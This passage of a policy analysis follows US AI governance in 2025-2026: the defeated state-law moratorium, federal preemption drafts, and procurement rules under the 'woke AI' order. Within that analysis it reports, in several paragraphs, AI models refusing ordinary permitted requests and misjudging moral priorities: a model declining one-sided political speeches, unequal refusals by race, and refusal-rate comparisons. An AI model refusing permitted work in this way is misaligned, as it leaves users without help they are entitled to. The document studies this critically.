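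In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Anthropic had wanted the government to keep and strengthen US AISI, and neither had made an issue of its name. The request closest to Lutnick's design came from OpenAI rather than the safety groups. OpenAI had asked for a single point of contact between companies and the government, and Lutnick called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government". The similar wording doesn't prove that he took the idea from OpenAI.

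Advocates may have helped the institute survive by asking only for security tests, but it also had other support. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI work in January, before they sent their comments, and the largest companies wanted the tests too. After the renaming, groups that wanted a stronger centre began to argue in the administration's terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argued that a national laboratory, alongside a stronger CAISI, would promote exports, protect American leadership and counter foreign competition. The federation is only a partial example, because it works on many areas of science policy besides AI risk. On the available evidence, safety advocates adapted to the British and American name changes but did not seek them.

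### What fairness researchers lost

British fairness researchers lost a possible ally with access to the models, and the prospect of government tools for finding bias in training data. The government had not abandoned the subject, since Kyle could point to other programmes in his department. But a scheme that supports remedies for bias cannot replace an institute that can examine an advanced model before its release. Someone outside a company has to be able to check its claim that an unreleased model treats men and women alike, and Kyle did not say who in government would now do this.

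American researchers lost more than those in Britain, where the government had at least told fairness researchers which other office to go to. In the March agreement, the American institute no longer listed the study of discrimination among useful skills, and it asked researchers to work on "ideological bias" instead. The agreement also dropped work on labelling AI-made content. Researchers who had joined the consortium under Biden could also expect hostile lawyers to search its papers for ordinary terms from their field.

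## The defeat of the ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. Congress had no national rules to replace them. Safety advocates opposed the ban, alongside trade unions, consumer groups and much of the populist right, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Republicans who turned against it talked mostly about children, musicians, states' rights and their dislike of the technology companies, and said very little about catastrophic risk.

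### What the ban would have blocked

The House text barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. An automated decision system meant any software that uses machine learning or statistics to produce a score or recommendation that materially influences a decision, so the ban covered much more than chatbots. The House exempted criminal penalties, laws that mainly help people adopt AI, and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, a defence of a later version, counts civil rights law among the general laws. A job applicant could therefore still have sued an employer whose software discriminated by race, but could not have relied on a statute written for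 AI.

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, examines which state laws the ban threatened. Haykel thought the ban would probably void an Illinois law against AI that discriminates in hiring and a Republican-sponsored Utah law that makes some businesses tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. He thought it might also void a Republican-sponsored Texas privacy law because that law lets people opt out of automated profiling. He expected rules on state agencies' own use of AI in California and New Hampshire to survive. The ban would also have blocked demanding rules for the most advanced models, such as New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill.

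Haykel did not object in principle to preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws. He granted that a single set of rules would spare small firms a good deal of expense and legal uncertainty. But he complained that Congress would be removing the states' rules without offering any of its own.

Three months earlier, his organisation had left discrimination out of its comment on the Action Plan. Now it listed the Illinois discrimination law first among the laws under threat. The ban applied to laws on bias and laws on catastrophic risk alike, so its opponents had little reason to separate the two.

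Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because budget bills of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most others need 60 of the 100 votes. Every provision in such a bill must directly affect the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on whether it does. Cruz therefore made compliance with the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. The bill offered states a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure within an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme.

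Lawmakers disputed how much money a state would lose if it regulated AI. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Cruz at first meant to shut such states out of the whole programme, then limited the penalty to the new fund. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, told The Texas Tribune that a loophole still put all of a state's programme funding at risk. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, read the revised text the same way. The parliamentarian let the provision stand, and Cruz declared the issue settled.

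### The five-year compromise and the vote

If all 47 Senate Democrats voted to remove the ban, they would still need four Republicans. The ban's four most determined Republican critics had been Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Cruz could perhaps save the ban by winning over one of them.

On Sunday 29 June he agreed with Blackburn to shorten the ban from ten years to five and to exempt laws on online child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. The second exemption mattered in Tennessee, where the ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

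But an exempt law still could not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary published that evening, pointed out that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI and so burdens it by design. They concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would probably lose their protection, and that companies would go to court over many others. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same criticism, which Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected with many others in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. A coalition of more than 130 organisations also objected.

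Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Steve Bannon and others also contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. By the end of Monday she had abandoned the agreement. She told Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate removed it at about 4:30 on Tuesday morning.

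Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99 votes suggest. Only a handful of the 53 Republicans had criticised the ban in public, so most of them must have decided to vote against it only once its defeat was clear. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group that lobbies on AI risk, told Woolf that everyone had come to see "the votes weren't there". After that, senators had nothing to gain by voting for the ban.

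### The Republicans who turned against it

Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the budget bill in May, but in June she said she hadn't known the ban was in it and would oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the ban still in it. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so party leaders had to take her seriously.

Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens. Attorneys general from 37 states also objected, 15 of them Republicans, according to IVN, a political news site. The conservative Club for Growth had argued for the ban by warning that states "like California & Colorado" would regulate AI to death. These objections weakened that argument,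 because Republicans in Arkansas, Texas, Utah and Tennessee had also passed AI laws and wanted to keep them.

Bannon gave opponents of the ban an audience on his podcast. Hawley promised there to get the ban removed, and the activist Mike Davis told listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech. Davis told AP that he had also texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral.

| Argument | Who made it | What they complained of |
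|---|---|---|
| Children | Blackburn; Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator | AI-made sexual images of children |
| Creators | Blackburn | Imitation of musicians' voices |
| States' rights | Greene, Paxton, the 17 governors | Congress stopping states from protecting their residents |
| Power of the companies | Bannon, Davis | A decade without rules for rich monopolists |
| Treatment of conservatives | Blackburn | Technology firms exploiting them |
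| Jobs | Republican dissenters in Congress | Work lost to AI |
| Faith | Christian ministers; Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's programme | Machines usurping the place of human beings |
| Catastrophic risk | Greene, briefly | Nobody knowing what AI will be able to do in ten years |

The religious arguments are more about AI in general than about this vote. The ministers who wrote to the White House in May asked for AI to advance "responsibly" and said they did not want to slow it down. Allen, who calls the attempt to build a godlike machine blasphemous, would presumably go further.

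Greene came closest to arguing from catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner quotes her as saying that it was "potentially dangerous" to restrict the states when nobody could predict AI's abilities. After the vote she wrote that federalism had survived and "humans are safe for now", as The Markup (2025) reported. She did not mention a pathogen, a cyberattack or a stolen model in either remark.

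The ban's supporters made far more use of national security arguments. House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the ban vital to national security, according to *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025). Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, called it critical to America's military future. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a press release from Cruz's side, opens by promising that the ban would help America beat China. Safety advocates had spent months telling Republicans that AI was a contest with China, and the ban's supporters were now using that argument against them.

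Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, called Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech" the differentiating factor in its defeat in the R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*. He may have preferred to blame animus rather than his own proposal, but Bannon and Davis said much the same about their own motives.

### What the safety groups contributed

Americans for Responsible Innovation and Beall both opposed the ban with arguments that populists already accepted. The group lobbied Congress on states' rights and consumer protection. Its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, told The Texas Tribune that new worries about work or online safety would arise over ten years, and state legislators had to be able to respond. Beall compared the ban to free trade agreements, saying they too had put innovation first and had consequences for Americans.

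The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas-based non-profit run by the campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, did campaign on catastrophic risk. It prepared advertisements reminding conservatives that some of their leaders, including Cruz, had once expressed alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue". It planned to run them on Newsmax, on Fox News's streaming service and online, mainly for viewers in Washington. Including Cruz was a clever choice, because he had called the existential dangers theoretical in July 2024. There is no evidence that the campaign changed a vote, and the group was still setting it up less than two weeks before the Senate acted.

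The public record shows almost no contribution from the security framing. Private briefings may have done more, since a senator who fears a rogue AI might still prefer to talk about children in public. A simpler explanation is that the governors wanted to keep their powers, the populists distrusted the companies, and Blackburn wanted to protect musicians. Americans for Responsible Innovation's best claim to influence is that it objected to the "disproportionate burden" clause over child safety and the imitation of musicians. That clause drew much of the criticism that preceded Blackburn's change of mind.

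MacKenzie gives much of the credit to Hawley, whom he describes as one of the first lawmakers to call for defeating the proposal. Safety advocates had joined an alliance whose other members had most of the votes.

### Blackburn's complaint about censorship

Blackburn said the ban could let technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She repeated the phrase a week later in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), a column celebrating the vote. She did not explain how the companies exploit conservatives, but most readers would have thought of the old complaint that platforms remove or hide conservatives' posts.

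In "Censorship's Next Frontier", House Republicans had argued that officials were using companies to suppress speech, and that Congress should therefore keep officials away from AI. Blackburn had a similar grievance but blamed the companies themselves, so she thought the states needed to restrain them. A promise that safety tests will never become speech rules is useful to someone who fears the government, but it does little for someone who fears Google and may want the government to be stricter.

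However, none of the state laws in Blackburn's column protects conservatives. She mentions Tennessee's protection for musicians, Arkansas's rules on copyright and sexual images, and North Dakota's ban on stalking people with robots and drones. Her complaint helped to justify keeping the states' powers, but she didn't ask the states to use them against political bias. A state that did so would have to decide what fair treatment of conservatives requires, and would run into the difficulty that "ideological bias" had caused in Van Beek's proposals.

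The suspicion of the companies had sources outside AI. Woolf describes a split in Trump's coalition between Silicon Valley figures, such as Elon Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and nationalists, such as Bannon, Greene and Tucker Carlson. The two sides had already fought over visas for foreign engineers. Geoffrey Miller would address the nationalist movement in September. By November, when Republican leaders tried to bring the ban back, the movement's complaints included chatbots that harm children, the loneliness of young men and the decline of reading. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies says Trump was taking advice from a representative of Big Tech when he should have been hearing from religious families and workers.

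Steinhauser thinks this is rooted in religion. He told Woolf that evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede humanity. If he is right, evangelicals have a reason to oppose superintelligence even when it works as intended, a reason that arguments about accidents and terrorists do not provide.

### Hawley's bill and the December order

Hawley did take up catastrophic risk. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part. The programme would gather evidence on loss of control, use by hostile powers, and threats to civil liberties and jobs. This went much further than the voluntary tests in the Action Plan. It shows that a populist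 can support a strict policy on catastrophic risk without treating jobs as a distraction from it. By December 2026 Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

Republican leaders failed in November 2025 to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main measures: a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the loss of some broadband money for states whose laws are "onerous". The administration had failed to get Cruz's broadband condition through Congress and was now trying a version of it by executive order.

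Bias featured prominently in this campaign. Trump singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination and claimed in the order that it might force AI models to give false answers. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. By then Colorado had already weakened its law. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both gone to court over it, and in May, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on notifying people. EPIC, a privacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

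The leading state laws on catastrophic risk, California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models, survived 2026, and Illinois added one of its own. By contrast, Colorado rewrote its law on AI bias, the best-known state law on the subject, under federal pressure. Colorado is only one case, though, and a state may rewrite a law for many reasons.

### The White House and the Utah bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked in sales at Google, wrote an AI bill, HB 286, that ought to have suited a conservative administration. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have to publish a safety plan, as well as a child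 protection plan if they ran a popular chatbot that minors might use. They would also have to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could sue. As the article describes it, the bill has no provision on bias or misinformation.

A committee of the Utah House approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Fiefia withdrew it. In June he won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, which suggests that his voters did not mind his independence.

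This was a fairly clean test of whether leaving out "woke" content could win White House support. A Republican in a Republican state wrote a bill about safety and children that omitted everything his party called "woke", and the White House still refused to negotiate over amendments. It evidently objected to a state regulating developers, so no change of wording could have satisfied it.

On 20 March the administration sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to stop states from enforcing both safety rules and discrimination rules. The proposal combined two subjects that safety advocates had worked hard to separate.

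The Future of Life Institute replied two days later in *Statement* (Jones, 2026). Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, attacked Big Tech and its friends in the administration for protecting a technology that "ravages families, eliminates jobs, and threatens to replace humans wholesale". He said nothing about bioweapons or political bias, although a year earlier Van Beek had offered Trump a ban on persuasive AI with an "ideological agenda". Kleinman objected to preemption "without meaningful guardrails", which left room for a bargain.

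### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a bargain in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, disclose their assessments before releasing a model, and pay licensed auditors to check their compliance every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year, ten times its existing budget.

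The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack, or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight. This is the short, closed list of harms that the Cato Institute had suggested a free-speech advocate could accept.

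In exchange, for three years the states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models. They could still regulate how people use them, and generally applicable civil rights laws would remain in force. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI-made content.

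The Act covers speech in a separate section. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that it would order a study of censorship and "jawboning", or informal pressure by officials on companies, followed by recommendations for legislation. This addressed the Republican complaint while keeping it separate from the audits. The Act came closer than any other federal text since Biden's order to the separation that safety advocates had been recommending.

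Several safety groups rejected the draft anyway. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that limiting the states' power to act would be "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. His group then ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht complains in *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of AI safety, that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

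Leicht says he liked the draft, but his explanation of the groups' behaviour is persuasive. The groups had beaten the 2025 ban as part of an alliance that ranged from trade unions to "fire-and-brimstone populists". Most of its members would never give up state laws on children or jobs in return for audits of advanced models. An organisation that accepted the trade would lose the allies who had made it strong. Leicht fears that politicians will learn to avoid the subject if proposing an ambitious safety bill leads to hostile advertising against them.

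The groups argue in their defence that the terms would improve if they waited, and events have partly supported this. The drafters split their text into smaller bills and on 23 July introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate discrimination, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones, and would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

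The bill may lose its Republican author over the improvement. By 1 December Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump would still have to sign whatever Congress passed.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington that day in which Fiefia took part. Fiefia doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year and said he would bring his bill back in Utah. Ideally, the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, he said, and the states would handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

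## The 2025 executive order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted to let the states keep regulating AI, President Trump signed executive order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". His administration published the Action Plan the same day. Trump used the government's power as a customer, which needed no vote in Congress, to tell federal agencies which language models they could buy and what to write into the contracts. In order 14179, six months earlier, he had only named freedom from "ideological bias" as an aim.

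### Trump's examples and principles

Trump gave his reasons at the start of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He wrote that ideological bias can make a model less accurate, and named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies. He defined DEI broadly, to include the suppression of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output, concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discrimination by race or sex.

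He gave three examples without naming the models. One model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, which matches the Google Gemini episode that Vance joked about in Paris. Another had refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people, though it made them for other races. A third had told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

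These are three different faults. The Viking pictures were historically wrong, which anyone can check. The refusal was unequal treatment, which a tester can look for by changing the race named in the request. The remark about the apocalypse was a moral judgement that ranked a small harm above an enormous one, a problem alignment researchers would recognise. Trump blamed all three on DEI, which he called "an existential threat to reliable AI". AE Studio had accused the left of mixing up existential risk and bias, but here a Republican president was applying the word "existential" to bias.

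The order sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

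The exception for judgements that users can see fits badly with the demand for neutrality. A company that tells users its model has a left-wing slant has arguably satisfied the exception, but its model isn't neutral. Trump leaned towards the lenient reading when he told his budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further by excluding any slant that a model merely picks up from its training data, as Mazeika and colleagues suspected models do.

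Trump also limited the order to federal purchases, writing that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays to take the system out of service. Trump told the budget office to allow for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive, and make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems.

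### What a vendor has to disclose

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had 120 days to write the guidance and took three weeks longer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", so the duty as written now applied equally to every kind of dogma.

For each language model it buys, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

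- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer describes permitted and forbidden uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

Large developers already publish most of this for ordinary customers, so a vendor can meet the minimum without measuring its model's political bias. Vought left each agency to decide whether it needed tests for political bias, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that he had directed vendors to measure and disclose it.

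An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of the vendor's bias tests. Vought suggested testing with pairs of prompts on political topics, where a tester compares the answers to two requests that differ only in their political side, such as a speech for a tax cut and one against it. An agency can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. In "Censorship's Next Frontier", House Republicans had worried about foreign regulation. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

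He exempted national security systems, broadly the government computers used for intelligence and military operations, but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too where practicable. The neutrality duty therefore binds a chatbot that drafts letters to veterans, but an intelligence agency can decide whether to apply it to its exempt systems. He also expected the principles to matter more in some ordinary purchases than in others. He wrote that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

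A more important exemption for catastrophic risk covers agencies' work on tests and standards for general use, which is much of what CAISI does. The order did not require CAISI to turn its methods for testing biological or cyber risks into tests of ideology. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How agencies wrote the principles into contracts

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Five days earlier, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, circulated a draft clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their systems truthful and neutral. The government could run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content" at any time and would not have to show contractors the questions.

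Keeping the questions secret stops a company from training its model to pass and from disputing the government's idea of what is ideological.

The Energy Department's contract clause is more detailed. According to the department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a model's default answers may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for bias, repeat its evaluations every year, and pay to correct any systematic bias the government finds. The clause does not apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

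The Energy Department's clause carries out an order against DEI, yet it calls for tests of "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and for documents on "bias and fairness testing". Officials must also consider a system's effect on civil rights before buying it. This is AI ethics and fairness work, and the department evidently saw no conflict with the order. A contractor might see one if its tests showed that a model describes doctors as men too often, because the obvious correction could look like the manipulation of sexual representation that Trump counted as DEI.

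Companies objected mainly that they could not keep the promise, because many government contractors resell or build on models they did not make. A contractors' coalition said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything such a model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

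GSA dropped much of this. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final clause, which took effect on 19 October, mostly removed the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement at George Washington University, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah". She thought the changes showed that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable.

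The Pentagon kept the principles. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) describes a 20 October memo in which the Pentagon's head of contracting policy called compliance mandatory and provided sample contract wording. Buyers may adapt that wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

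| Contract terms | Duty on neutrality | If the vendor falls short |
|---|---|---|
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system neutral | GSA can suspend use; after termination the vendor pays to remove the system |
| Energy Department, May 2026 | Neutral default answers, bias tests and corrections at the vendor's expense | A period to fix the fault, then withheld payment, suspension or termination |
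| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No general ban on partisan judgements; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy | GSA can suspend use at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | The order's two principles, with documents suited to the risk | 15 business days to answer a notice, then contractual remedies if the vendor won't correct the fault |

The reports by Harper, MeriTalk and FedScoop on the October terms mention no agency refusing or ending a contract under the order. This is weak evidence that none did, because many of the terms were only weeks old and an agency that dislikes a model's politics can choose another bidder without citing the order. The government did ban Anthropic's products that year, but FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* traces the ban to a dispute with the Pentagon over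 permitted military and surveillance uses.

### When a model declines a political request

Suppose a Labor Department official asks a chatbot for a speech arguing that diversity programmes harm white workers. The chatbot declines because its developer has told it not to write one-sided advocacy on divisive subjects.

The truth-seeking principle hardly applies, since she asked for advocacy. If she had asked how many employers run such programmes, a refusal would be much harder to defend, although Trump's order, read narrowly, required truthful answers and did not expressly forbid a model to refuse to answer.

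Under the neutrality principle, the answer depends on how the chatbot treats the opposite request. If it will write a speech in favour of diversity programmes, its refusal closely resembles Trump's example of the pictures, and an agency could reasonably call it a breach. If it declines both speeches, the developer can say it treats the two sides alike. A critic might reply that choosing which subjects are too divisive is itself a political judgement. If the developer has published the rule, it could then point to the exception for judgements that users can readily see.

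Paired prompts would only partly settle the matter. Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs and the model refuses 18 of the conservative requests (9%) and 6 of the progressive ones (3%). The gap could reflect bias, but some of the 18 may ask for speeches claiming that Trump won the 2020 election, and no progressive request matches those exactly. A model that declines them because the claim is false is following the truth-seeking principle, yet the tester would count each refusal as a breach of neutrality. Someone has to decide which requests are equivalent before the percentages mean anything. Anthropic, which publishes its own test of political even-handedness, has to make the same choice.

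The contract's wording also matters. Under the Energy Department's clause, the chatbot could write the speech without breaching the contract, because the official explicitly asked for that perspective. A refusal would probably comply too if the model treated both sides alike. GSA's March draft was far stricter. It provided that a system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", so even a balanced refusal would have broken the contract.

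GSA added that this did not require a company to retrain its model. In principle, the vendor would have had to remove a filter or an instruction in the system prompt, but could have kept a reluctance the model learned in training. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, a law firm's analysis, doubts that anyone can separate the two cleanly, and complains that GSA did not define what counts as a discretionary policy.

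The missing definition matters beyond speeches, because a company's refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen is also its own policy unless a law requires it. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), a coalition of civil rights groups asked GSA to revise both the sentence on refusals and the licence that contained it, which let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA pulled back from that licence in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

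For the Labor Department's chatbot, the developer would have to provide its acceptable use policy, which might already contain the rule on advocacy. If the department asked for more, the developer would also disclose the relevant part of the system prompt, a description of any filter that blocks political content, and the results of its paired tests. A reseller that had added its own filters would disclose those too. The department might then decide to accept the rule. It could also ask for a version that accepts the department's own instructions, since customisable instructions are among the features Vought told agencies they could look for.

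### The Action Plan's instructions to NIST

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* had a section on free speech as well as measures on weapons risks. It said that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide that Dean Ball had blamed for turning many Republicans against AI safety.

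*Trump’s Plan for AI*, by CSET, the Georgetown centre that had commented on the plan, notes that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The administration may have been thinking of NIST's generative AI profile, which does mention it. If so, it directed NIST to the wrong document. The framework does cover equity and the environment, as Ball had complained.

Deleting such passages would remove some of the evidence that Ball and Cruz had used against NIST, which should help safety advocates who want Republicans to trust the agency, but it would not add anything about catastrophic risk.

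The edits could also reach further than the framework's voluntary status suggests, because the Energy Department told its contractors to follow NIST's framework and GSA's March draft required documentation consistent with it. Cato feared that voluntary standards could become mandatory in this way, and an administration that wants misinformation and bias left out of them could use the same route.

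### The argument that the order is itself censorship

Nine days after Trump signed the order, the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, criticized it in *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025). The center argues that somebody has to define truth and neutrality, and that under this order officials who serve Trump will do it. Because the administration denies climate change and rejects transgender identity, companies will learn that these are the "neutral" positions. The center also argues that the order is vague enough that an agency head could press a company to suppress reports of a security lapse or a conflict of interest.

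Companies could comply crudely, with a filter that blocks a subject. In 2024 ChatGPT refused to answer questions about the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain but would discuss "Jonathan L. Zittrain", and a filter on "climate change" would likewise miss "global warming". The Brennan Center worries more about subtler methods. A developer could instruct a model to define gender as two sexes, have it treat Trump's orders as authoritative, or train it on articles that deny climate science. Users would get answers that sound objective and wouldn't know that anyone had shaped them.

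The argument then extends to the public, because developers build government and consumer products on the same models. A student asking ChatGPT about climate change might get the answer the company had prepared for a federal agency. Developers have a lot of money at stake, since in July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Trump had recently threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts after he quarrelled with Musk. Even a company that could win a First Amendment case against that kind of pressure might give in rather than spend years in court.

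The administration's defence, as far as the documents state it, is that the government is choosing what to buy. Trump said he did not want to regulate models sold to the public, but that the government was obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Vought presented his guidance as a way to increase trust in AI. A government buying encyclopaedias for its offices is entitled to prefer accurate ones, and companies that dislike the terms can refuse the contract.

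This defence works well for the order's accuracy requirements but less well for its ideological ones. A purchasing rule gives officials the kind of leverage over developers that House Republicans had warned about in "Censorship's Next Frontier". Biden had asked for recommendations on "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory" outputs in AI that agencies used or bought. Trump wrote his own list of objectionable ideas into the rules for buying AI and made compliance a condition of payment. Anyone who thought Biden's recommendations threatened free speech should find Trump's contract terms at least as worrying.

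The order has since been applied more mildly than the Brennan Center feared. The center had acknowledged that this could happen, since Trump gave vendors some latitude and companies might change their messaging more than their models. Vought mostly asked for documents, did not prescribe a correct view on climate or gender, and let agencies adjust a model without changing the version that students use. GSA then removed most of the language on ideology. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the scaled-back clause would have "significantly fewer harmful effects", though an official could still use it to coerce a vendor.

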